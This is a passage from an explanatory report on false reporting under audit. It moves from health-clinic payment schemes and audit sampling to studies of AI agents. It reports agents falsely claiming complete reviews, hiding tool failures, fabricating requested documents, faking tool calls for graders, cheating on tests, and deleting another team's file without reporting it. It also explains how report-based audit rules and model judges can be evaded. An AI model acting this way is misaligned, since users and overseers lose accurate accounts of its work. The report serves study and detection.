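Paying for each report is most dangerous when every extra false report brings in more money. Gavi's payments to governments worked this way, as did the circumcision payments that Gorman and colleagues studied in Zimbabwe. The Pakistani scheme stopped paying at 36 visits, which was close to what workers were reporting anyway, and the share of false reports didn't rise.

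Pay can make reports more accurate if it gets people to do the work, since a health worker who has visited a family has no need to invent the visit. This works only if she still has time to go. Offering a higher rate on Saturday to a worker who is 15 visits behind would give her more reason to make them up, because she can't walk to 15 homes in an afternoon. Higher pay would likewise give a clinic that has run out of vaccine more reason to report doses it didn't give. Before raising the payment for a service, a program should therefore find out whether staff can provide more of it.

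Removing the payment for each service wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The Pakistani workers with the flat bonus earned the same however many visits they reported, yet more than half of their late-week reports were false. They still had a quota and a deadline, and their reports were very unlikely to be checked.

As is common in health programs, Zambia's pilot paid clinics for each service only after someone had checked their records. Grover and colleagues don't report whether a higher chance of an external audit made those clinics' reports more accurate. The Brazilian results suggest that checking should work best where it produces evidence the clinic can't easily dispute and the program then withholds the money. A simple test would be to repeat the Pakistani experiment with one more group, whose members earn the same rate per visit but lose the whole bonus if an auditor finds that one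 of their visits didn't happen.

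## Choosing which reports to check, and what checking costs

Threatening to withhold payment only works if someone checks, and auditors can visit only so many clinics. A program has to decide how many reports to check and how to pick them. If a share f of all reports is false and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one false report is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 5 percent of reports are false. Each check has a 95 percent chance of picking a true report, so the chance that 59 checks all pick true ones is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. That means 59 checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false report, whether the program receives five thousand reports or five million. A small program needs somewhat fewer checks. If seven of 140 clinics over-reported, 48 visits would give the same chance of including at least one of them.

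Estimating how common false reports are takes about five times as many checks. The last column of the table gives the number of checks needed to estimate the share of false reports to within half its value, such as 5 percent plus or minus 2.5 points.

| Share of reports that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting one | Checks to estimate the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,522 |
| 5% | 59 | 292 |
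| 20% | 14 | 62 |

An auditor who made 59 checks and found three false reports would estimate that 5 percent of reports are false, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent.

The formula assumes that checking a false report always exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false reports examined, the auditor needs 119 checks instead of 59. But extra recounts would hardly help find invented patients. The formula also assumes that auditors pick reports independently. Checks concentrated in a few districts, as Gavi's were, reveal less about a country than the same number spread across it.

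Finding one false report is also much easier than catching most of them. A program that checks a random tenth of its reports will, on average, catch a tenth of the false ones. To catch more without making more visits, it has to guess which reports are false.

### Aiming checks at likely over-reporters

Risk-based sampling can work only if a program can predict where over-reporting is more likely. *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* found that in Benin, the average gap between reported and verified numbers ranged from 4 percent for new users of family planning to 51 percent for patients referred to hospital. The gap for a given service stayed fairly stable over time, and some clinics and districts had persistently larger gaps than others.

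Clinic characteristics may also help auditors choose which reports to check. In *Factors associated with misreporting in performance-based financing in Burkina Faso*, Kuunibe, Lohmann and colleagues (2019) linked the probability of misreporting to the number of clinical staff, the population a clinic serves and its distance from the district office. They could not explain these links, and they counted under-reporting as misreporting. In Zimbabwe, Gorman and colleagues looked for risk factors using the results of patient tracing instead of recounts.

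Grover and colleagues tested whether a computer could guess which clinics had over-reported. Using the 2013 reports and recounts from their 140 Zambian clinics, they compared four machine-learning methods with several ways of picking clinics at random. The best method was a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about a clinic, and combines their answers to predict whether the clinic over-reported. They trained the forest on data from the first quarter and applied it to the other three.

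| Method | What the figure measures | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Share of visited clinics that over-reported | 19% | 15% | 23% | 20% |
| Last quarter's over-reporters first | Share of visited clinics that over-reported | – | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Random forest | Share of all clinics labeled correctly | 87% | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| Calling every clinic honest | Share of all clinics labeled correctly | 81% | 85% | 77% | 80% |

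Grover and colleagues conclude that the forest does far better than random sampling by comparing the first three rows, which measure different things. Random sampling finds over-reporters at the rate at which they occur. The forest's accuracy also counts the honest clinics it correctly labeled honest, and most clinics were honest. The last row, calculated from the study's over-reporting rates, gives the accuracy of a rule that labels every clinic honest. That rule would have been nearly as accurate as the forest in the first two quarters and more accurate in the fourth.

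A fair comparison would use the share of clinics flagged by the forest that had really over-reported. The study gives a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85 for the first quarter, but these are probably averages over honest and over-reporting clinics, so that share remains unknown. If both figures were for the 26 over-reporting clinics alone, the forest would have made only six or seven mistakes among 140 clinics, and its accuracy would have been about 95 percent instead of 87.

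### Predicting an audit with its own result

A more serious problem is that the forest's inputs included the results of the audit. Grover and colleagues list the inputs as the reported and audit-verified counts for nine services, the clinic's district and the audit probability the clinic had been told. The study defines over-reporting by comparing the bonuses due on the two sets of counts, so anyone who had both sets and the payment rates could work out the right answer for every clinic with simple arithmetic.

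A program choosing which clinics to audit next month would not yet have the verified counts, only the clinics' reports, their past results and some background facts. The notes to the study's charts of which inputs mattered most refer to both tally sheets and monthly reports, which fits the description in the text. In an earlier version of the paper, Grover and colleagues advise programs to apply the trained model to reported data alone, but they don't show how well that works.

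The forest made mistakes even though its inputs contained the answer, probably because each question in a decision tree usually concerns one number, such as whether a clinic reported more than 40 births, while over-reporting depends on the ratio between two sums of nine products. A forest could easily fail to learn that ratio from only 140 examples, 26 of them over-reporters. Logistic regression, another of the methods, classified only a third of the clinics correctly in the later quarters, so reversing all its answers would have made about two-thirds of them correct.

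When the researchers added facts that a program knows in advance, such as a clinic's type, location and number of staff, accuracy fell slightly. So the study leaves open whether a model can identify over-reporters before an audit. A proper test would give the model the current report and earlier audit results, then compare the clinics it flags with those later found to have over-reported.

The study has better evidence for a much simpler rule, which is to visit last quarter's over-reporters first and choose the rest of the 28 visits at random. Under this rule, 39 to 45 percent of the clinics visited had over-reported, about twice the random rate or more. The true advantage may be larger. Of the 26 clinics that over-reported in the first quarter, 15 did so again in the second, and those 15 alone would make up 54 percent of 28 visits, but the study reports at most 45 percent.

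This rule depends on knowing which clinics over-reported last time. The researchers had recounts for all 140 clinics, but a program that had visited only 28 at random in the first quarter would have found about five over-reporters, and only about three of those would have over-reported again. The rule is better suited to programs like Zambia's, where district committees already compare every clinic's reports with its records, than to programs that have to visit each clinic to check its reports.

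### A saving made of fines

Grover and colleagues estimate that replacing random choice with the forest would cut the cost of verification from $2,039 to $728 per clinic. They calculate the cost of auditing n clinics as

total cost = n × (cost per visit − p × fine) + fixed cost

where p is the share of visited clinics caught over-reporting. For a single clinic they use $800 for the visit, $1,600 for what they call the average cost, and a fine of $1,900, which is the clinic's whole bonus for the quarter. With random choice, p is 19 percent and the result is 2,400 − 0.19 × 1,900, or $2,039. With the forest they set p at 88 percent, which gives 2,400 − 0.88 × 1,900, or $728.

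The program spends $2,400 on the audit in both cases. The $1,311 difference comes entirely from taking more bonuses away from clinics. That money matters to the program's budget, but the program saves no fuel or staff time.

The numbers are also doubtful. The 88 percent is the accuracy of one version of the forest, but the formula uses it as a hit rate. Even a perfect forecaster couldn't sustain that rate for more than about 30 visits, because only 26 clinics over-reported that quarter. The $1,600 is an average over all the clinics audited, so it should already include the $800 for the visit. Without the double counting, the formula gives $1,239 for random choice and minus $72 for the forest, which would mean the program made a small profit from each audit.

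Because the formula counts fines as savings, it would show verification at its most expensive if the threat of audits made every clinic honest and p fell to zero. A program that never collects fines also pays the full cost of its audits, however well it chooses what to check. Officials in Benin often preferred a conversation to a penalty, and *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* cites research from Burundi that found sanctions rare and only partly applied.

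Better targeting can still save money by reducing the visits needed to find a given number of over-reporters. Visits chosen at random find one 19 percent of the time, so finding ten takes about 53 visits. Returning to last quarter's over-reporters raises the hit rate to 45 percent, and finding ten then takes about 23 visits. At $800 a visit, that lowers the cost from about $42,000 to about $18,000.

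### What programs spend on verification

There are few published figures on the cost of checking, and they cover different things.

| Program | Cost of checking | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia, 2012–2014 | 1.5% of all spending | One round of external audits |
| Burundi, 2011 | 1% of all spending | Apparently counter-verification only |
| Burundi, national program | 16% of all costs | Verification as a whole |
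| Argentina | About 10% of the maximum bonuses | Contracts with outside verifiers |
| Benin, 2013–2014 | 50 cents per dollar of bonuses | Recounts, quality checks and patient tracing |

Zambia's 1.5 percent came to about $225,000 out of $15 million. The program originally planned an external audit every six months, which at the same price would have cost about 6 percent over two years, but it carried out only one. The figure excludes the continuous checking by district committees, which, according to Grover and colleagues, surely cost more.

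Grover and colleagues take the 1 percent figure for Burundi from Renaud's World Bank case study in *Verification of Performance in Result-Based Financing (RBF)*. Every quarter, Burundi's outside agency draws one district in each of four provinces and visits the hospital and a quarter of the health centers there. The provinces rotate so that each gets its turn within a year. If a province has three districts, a given health center has about a one-in-12 chance of a visit in a year. The fine for a gap of 10 to 20 percent is a tenth of the bonus, so the expected loss from this layer of checking is less than 1 percent of one quarter's bonus. Most of the deterrence has to come from the more frequent first round of checks, which also help explain the much higher figure of 16 percent for verification as a whole. When nongovernmental organizations ran Burundi's pilot, verification took 25 to 30 percent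 of the budget.

Argentina's program, Plan Nacer, paid provinces instead of clinics. Its contracts for outside verification cost 6.7 percent of the basic payments made for each enrolled person. Those payments were 60 percent of what a province could receive, and the performance bonus was the other 40 percent. The contracts therefore cost about 4 percent of the maximum total, or 10 percent of the maximum bonus. This calculation uses figures from Perazzo and Josephson's *Verification of Performance in Results-Based Financing Programs*. The earlier version of the Zambian paper gives the 10 percent as a share of all payments, which doesn't follow from these figures.

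Benin's costs are the best documented. Between July 2013 and June 2014, the program paid clinics $1,936,075 in bonuses and spent $958,484 on verification. Patient tracing by community organizations took 61 percent of the verification money, or about 30 cents for each dollar of bonuses. Grover and colleagues give 30 cents for Benin because they count only this second layer of checks. Despite this expense, nobody systematically analyzed the results of the tracing. The ratio of verification spending to bonuses may be unusually high because the program was part of a trial and also verified the comparison clinics, which received no performance bonuses.

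Another program in Benin spent much less on checking. *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin* describes a scheme run with the Belgian development agency in five districts with about 1.76 million people. Health workers checked one another's results for €106,714 a year, and groups of patients did the counter-verification for €28,965. Together, these checks cost about eight euro cents per inhabitant, compared with about 40 US cents for verification in the larger program. The comparison is rough because the Belgian scheme listed €177,488 of technical assistance separately, and some of that probably supported the checks.

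None of these budgets reflects all the drawbacks of checking. In the larger Benin program, the agency's field staff spent about two-thirds of their time on verification in mid-2015, and they complained that this left too little time to coach clinics. Clinics waited three and a half to eight months for their bonuses, partly because of the checks and partly because of slow procedures in the capital. After eight months, a nurse may no longer connect a bonus with the work that earned it.

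### When the report decides whether anyone checks it

If auditors reduce these costs by checking only the reports that look suspicious, clinics can learn what looks suspicious and avoid it. If auditors visit every clinic that reports more than 50 births, a clinic with 40 births can report 49 without triggering a visit. If they look for sudden jumps, it can add two invented births a month. If they recount only the services with the highest payments, it can inflate its counts of the others. Grover and colleagues recognize that clinics may adapt to a predictive model, and that random selection doesn't have this weakness.

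Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze the problem mathematically for language models in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. The reports they study explain the reasons for an answer rather than describe completed work. A model answers a question, then scores each factor in the question from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. The checker replaces a factor, three times by default, and measures how often the answer changes. In one case, a model was told that Helen had done badly on the math questions in an interview and John had done well, and it answered that John was good at math. It scored gender at zero, but the answer changed when the checker changed the gender.

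The checker can't afford to test every factor. For each factor it does test, the model loses points according to the squared difference between its score and the test result. On average the loss is

(reported influence − true influence)² + true influence × (1 − true influence) ÷ number of tests

The second part is noise. A factor that changes the answer half the time can't change it in exactly half of three tests, so even an honest model loses some points. With a true influence of 0.5 and three tests, an honest score of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average and a false score of 0 loses 0.333. If the checker picks factors without looking at the scores, honest scores lose the fewest points on average.

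If the chance of testing a factor is proportional to the importance score the model reports for it, the checker never tests a factor with a score of zero. A model that gives every factor a zero therefore avoids all tests and loses no points, while a model that reports honestly keeps losing a few to noise. Awarding bonus points for each reported factor doesn't solve this, because the model then gains by reporting influence for factors that had none.

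The remedy is to set aside a fixed share of the tests and spread them over all factors regardless of the scores. The rest can still follow the report. Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty beats reporting all zeros once the fixed share is above a certain threshold. If every factor has the same true influence d and the checker runs n tests on each one it picks, their formula simplifies to

threshold = (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d + n × d)

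With an influence of 0.9 and three tests, the threshold is under 4 percent. With an influence of 0.5, it is 25 percent for three tests and 10 percent for nine. More precise checks therefore allow a smaller fixed share, because honest reporters have less risk of an unlucky result to avoid.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a perfectly calculating agent, using test results from five commercial language models on four sets of questions. When tests followed the report, the agent falsely gave zeros to 37 percent of the factors. The other 63 percent probably had no influence, since exactly that share became inflated when the researchers added the bonus, so the agent seems to have hidden nearly every factor that mattered. With a tenth of the tests set aside, it reported truthfully about 98 percent of the time with each of three scoring formulas. The proof compares honesty only with reporting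 all zeros, but in the simulations honesty also beat partial distortions.

The researchers also tested which reports the language models would choose, though not with the 10 percent share. They offered the models a list of possible reports, including an honest one and one with all zeros. With the expected reward printed beside each option, the models overwhelmingly chose the zeros when tests followed the report and the honest report when they didn't. When the models had a single try and had to work out the rewards from a description of the rules, they chose the honest report much less often and adapted only weakly to the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, their choices moved in the predicted direction.

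### How large the random share should be

Clinic checks probably need more than 10 percent of visits to be random. A model that hides a factor in this game avoids only a small loss from noise, whereas a clinic that invents patients gets paid for them. Suppose a Zambian program can visit 28 of 140 clinics each quarter and chooses three of them at random. A clinic that has learned to look ordinary has about a 2 percent chance of a visit. If it gains $100 by over-reporting and must repay that when caught, the fine would have to exceed about $4,570, more than twice its quarterly bonus, to make over-reporting unprofitable. With 14 random visits, the chance rises to 10 percent and a fine of just over $900 is enough. Both figures hold only if the visit always exposes the false report, the program always collects the fine, and nobody else is checking.

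Random visits also give auditors information about clinics they don't suspect. If they visit only 28 suspects and find that 12 over-reported, they learn little about the other 112 clinics. Training a model only on the clinics it selected causes the same problem, so Grover and colleagues recommend retraining it from time to time on a fresh random sample. Fourteen random visits a quarter add up to 56 a year. If a fifth of clinics over-report, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points. A program could then tell whether over-reporting had become rare, but not whether it had fallen from 20 percent to 15.

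## Controlled tests of whether AI agents report truthfully

Unlike a health program that visits a fifth of its clinics and has to guess about the rest, researchers who test AI agents can check every report because the software logs every run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using a test called OverclaimBench in which agents review a folder of files and then describe what they covered.

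### Reviews with unread files

OverclaimBench has five tasks, each ending in a one-page brief for the user. Before running any agents, the researchers planted defects in the files, such as code in a billing service that stores full card numbers.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
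| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The researchers didn't break any tools or hide any files, so an agent could always finish the review. The files for each task also fit within every commercial model's context window. The largest task filled 76 percent of the smallest window.

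Smyth and colleagues ran eight commercial models in their makers' own software and used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, to run four models with downloadable weights. Each model did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs in total.

To measure coverage, they searched the transcripts for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result, whether the main agent or a subagent (a helper agent that handles part of the job) opened it. Even by this generous rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent.

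A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then received each of those 774 reports with a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched. It found that 409 reports explicitly claimed a full review, 213 didn't mention that the review was incomplete, and 152 disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, a total of 622 reports, or 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews.

In one run of the proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one proof but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

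| Model | Runs with untouched files | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
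| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 244 of 400 | 150 | 33 | 61 |

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims.

### What counts as a touched file

The measure counts a file as read if the agent received even one line of it, so it misses some false claims. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent saw fewer than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had received only 57 percent of their lines, and the run still counted as complete. Requiring every line would have lowered the share of runs that passed from 32.1 percent to 19.3 percent.

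In other cases the measure may be too strict. Suppose an agent searches all 221 files of the payments service for a dangerous command and finds it in ten. The other 211 count as untouched because the search returned no text from them, although the agent could truthfully report that it had searched every file. The judge's instructions partly allow for this, since a report counts as an explicit false claim only if it says the agent read files in full. Reports from such runs are more likely to be counted as not mentioning a gap than as false claims.

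Like a recount, the measure doesn't distinguish mistakes from deception. If an agent doesn't notice that a tool's output was shortened and reports reading all of it, the judge still classes the report as a false claim.

A transcript can show that a file reached the model, but not that the model checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the defective proofs on its own to approve or reject. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. Its reports from those runs also stated that every step in the file had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. A coverage check would find nothing wrong with those runs.

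All of this assumes the transcript is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they had a reason to tamper with them.

### Whether silence is a false report

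Only the 409 explicit claims clearly count as false completion claims, because a false claim requires a statement. They occurred in 52.8 percent of the incomplete reviews and 35.9 percent of all runs.

The other 213 reports are harder to classify. The instructions asked agents to describe the scope of their review, but these agents left out some of that information. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and then listed the parts it had inspected. Every number in the statement was true, but Terra had never opened 85 of the modules. Compiling a module only checks that a computer can process it, yet a reader could easily assume that Terra had read all 221.

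The comparison between the models depends on whether reports that leave the gap unmentioned count as misleading. If they do, Grok 4.6 misled the user in 76 percent of its incomplete reviews and Claude Opus 5 in 59 percent. If only explicit claims count, Grok's share drops to 10 percent, while Opus's stays at 59 percent because it never left the gap unmentioned. A company choosing between the two would need to decide which kind of report harms it more.

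Verdicts from the model judge also varied most at this boundary. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict each time for 91.1 percent of them. Its verdicts differed on the other 69, and for 43 of those the difference was mainly between an explicit claim and an unmentioned gap. These repeats show that the judge is consistent, but it could still misread a certain kind of report all eight times.

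### False claims and missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file. The first rate is about 1.8 times the second. (In one place, the paper describes this as the chance of missing at least one defect in a run, but the counts are of individual defects.)

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8 percent. Many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to find. The 1.8 figure has the same problem because it pools five tasks of different difficulty, and agents may have made more false claims on the harder ones.

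The clearest result is that agents rarely reported defects when they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in the tool results, and 1.8 percent of the time otherwise. Users who know that an agent left files unread can ask it to read them or have someone else do it, but a false claim that it read everything gives them no reason to.

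### Reviews that agents share out

Subagents can read more files, but they add a step between the work and the report. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half and forbade them in the rest.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
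| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Calculated from these shares, the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183. Requiring subagents therefore made misleading reports less likely overall, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so in its report. The two sets of incomplete reviews may not be comparable, though, because with subagents, agents completed many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete.

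Smyth and colleagues quote a related warning from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document the company publishes with the model: Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### When the task can't be done

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks that were impossible to do as requested and checked whether the agents reported the problem. They wrote 200 tasks, 40 for each of five obstacles, and tested 11 models, which newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5, one of the 11, judged the final reports.

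| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answering without reporting the problem | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the similar file without disclosing it | 54% | 3–90% |
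| There is no tool for downloading a document | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
| The document doesn't exist online | Not reporting that it was missing | 61% | 0–83% |

In some transcripts, the evidence against a claim appears right before the claim. One agent looked for a dose of the drug Xarelto, and its log contained "Dose found: None", but its answer still gave a specific dose.

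When the document didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one under the requested name in 45 percent of runs, without indicating that it was fake. Some then analyzed it as if they had downloaded it. A user who only checked that the file existed would not have noticed. GPT-5 also wrote such files but always labeled them as synthetic, so it scored zero for concealment on these tasks. On the tasks with no download tool, it failed to report the problem 72.5 percent of the time.

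Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, so an agent could not explain a problem without breaking that instruction. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three models, concealment rates fell from 87.5–95 percent to 47.5–72.5 percent. In a separate test, they told the same three models not to guess and to report problems promptly, and the rates fell from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent.

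*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which the agent had a special tool for reporting failure. With this tool, concealment dropped from 92.5 to 25 percent when the reading tool was broken, but only from 52.5 to 45 percent when a similar file was nearby. An agent that has found a usable file can still produce an answer, so it may have less reason to report a failure.

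Agents may also be more likely to report a failure when it is obvious. In a small experiment with agents that operate a web browser, two models each tried four simple tasks 20 times, and a program checked the page afterward. The agents failed but reported success in 91 of the 160 runs, and they didn't report a failure in any of them. But when the experimenter ended one model's session halfway through a login, that model reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

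A login page that has reappeared is hard to overlook, but an agent that fails a counting task may have lost count and believe its report. However, the interruption result comes from one model on one task, and Guo and colleagues found agents concealing errors that were plain in their tools' output.

### Claims compared with end states

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the databases the agents were supposed to change. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A run fails if the database doesn't end up as the task requires.

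Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. The agent's closing message claimed success in 616 of the failures, admitted failure or handed over the case in 753, and was unclear in 361. So 36 percent of the failures, or about 6 percent of all runs, came with a claim of success. The share of failures ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Advani sorted the messages automatically by looking for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A manual check of 200 failures agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels. But the sorting rule uses only the closing message and the fact that the run failed. If an agent gave a customer a refund that company policy forbade, and then truthfully reported the refund, the rule would label the report a false success. An auditor therefore has to check whether the reported action took place, as well as whether the task failed.

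False claims of success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3 percent (15 runs) in the telephone tasks. The simulated customer in the telephone tasks could check the result, much as a traced patient can. Advani treats this explanation for the lower share as a hypothesis, because only one of the three settings allowed such a check and that setting also differed in other ways.

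The second test, AppWorld, avoids the problem of interpreting messages because agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database after using simulated apps for things like email and payments. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a result. These agents used much older models, such as GPT-4o. Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished, because their entries gave no information about how they assessed their work.

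### How well model judges detect false claims

Advani also tested whether other language models, acting as judges, could spot the false claims of success in tau2-bench. A judge's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five judges and several kinds of instructions, the best score was 0.64, even though some judges received the full requirements of the task.

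Advani argues that confident closing language misleads the judges. Three of them rated runs with confident endings as much more complete than runs that admitted failure, whether or not the run had succeeded. But an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so some gap between the two is reasonable. Removing the closing message is a better test. When it was removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64, three other judges improved, and one got worse. With only about 200 runs in the comparison, changes this small could be due to chance. Confident language probably misleads judges somewhat, but they were still far from reliable without the closing message.

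The judges did no better on AppWorld, where the best score was 0.54. There they saw only the agent's sequence of requests and, in some versions, the task. That may be too little evidence for any judge.

A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It counts words and word pairs in a transcript and learns from labeled examples which ones tend to go with false claims. It scored 0.83 on tasks it wasn't trained on. An auditor who reviewed the 10 percent of runs it ranked most suspicious would catch 72 percent of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. With the best model judge, the auditor would catch 13 percent. About half of the runs in the judge's test set were false successes, compared with about 7 percent in the program's, but adjusting for this difference raises the judge's figure only to roughly 15 percent.

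The program recognizes patterns in a particular setting, so it works less well in others. Its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the program and the judges changed their verdicts in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. On AppWorld, a similar program scored 0.95 using only the sequence of requests. In a typical false success there, the agent made many requests to look something up, but none that would have changed anything, before it recorded success.

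Model judges can do well when the evidence is plain. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks on which they could cheat by editing the test files or hard-coding the expected answers. A model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, and such cheating leaves traces in code that the judge can read. The judge in OverclaimBench also had an easier task than Advani's judge, because it received a list of the untouched files and only had to interpret the report.

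### Sound reports of unsound analyses

An agent can report accurately what it did and still mislead the user about what the results mean. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this by testing 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control.

In a typical task, an agent has to find out whether a factory can keep its parts within the specified size. A standard index measures this, but it means little if the manufacturing process is unstable, so the agent should check stability first and stop or change its approach if the check fails. Many decision points came in two versions, only one of which had data that allowed the agent to continue, so an agent that always stopped would do as badly as one that never stopped.

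At these matched points, agents made the right choice 92 percent of the time when they should have continued and 19 percent of the time when they shouldn't have. In 174 cases, the agent ran an analysis after correctly calculating the failing result that ruled it out.

An agent can run the wrong analysis without misreporting it, for example by calculating the index, seeing that it is invalid, and leaving it out of the report. Peng and colleagues' automatic scoring counted this as an error, so they also asked quality-control experts to read a sample of reports without knowing which model had written them. In 32 sampled cases, the agent had wrongly continued. Seventeen of those reports relied on the invalid results, and the other 15 withheld them or used an acceptable alternative. After weighting the sample, Peng and colleagues estimate that reports acted on invalid evidence at 47 percent of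 the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course, with an interval of 31 to 61 percent. Three model judges agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with one another.

Most of these reports would pass a check for false completion claims, because the agent did run the analysis it described. An auditor would have to know the statistical rules to find the problem.

Telling agents that stopping was acceptable raised GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions to stop or change course from 23 to 79 percent, but its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82 to 67 percent. The instruction helped most of the other models much less.

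### Cheating by the newest models

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers many of the latest models, but it measures cheating rather than false reports, giving the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

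A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model's reports are truthful. An agent might follow every rule and still claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one, and an agent that cheats may admit it in its report. Sometimes the two problems occur together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario from the tracker in which an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

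Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried this with models that had attempted to break the rules of cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models tested included Claude Opus 4.7, which cheated in 9.1 percent of its 475 runs, and GPT-5.4, which cheated in 14.1 percent of the same number. When AISI asked them afterward, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some reported the action but described it as allowed, and AISI thinks they may have misunderstood the rules.

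Developers' system cards come closer to measuring false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score false completion claims, though they don't quote the scores, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors it found in coding work. Running OverclaimBench on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would compare them directly with the older models. Smyth and colleagues are keeping the files private so that future models can't train on them, but plan to share them with vetted researchers.

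## False reports by AI agents in everyday use

Researchers need logs of people doing their own jobs to learn how often agents misreport ordinary work, but few people publish such logs. The main public collection is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which holds about 6,000 sessions in which programmers used coding agents on open-source projects. The programmers had installed a logging tool and agreed to make the logs public. Almost all the agents ran on Claude models from early 2026 or earlier, which newer versions have replaced.

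### Checking 435 reports against their transcripts

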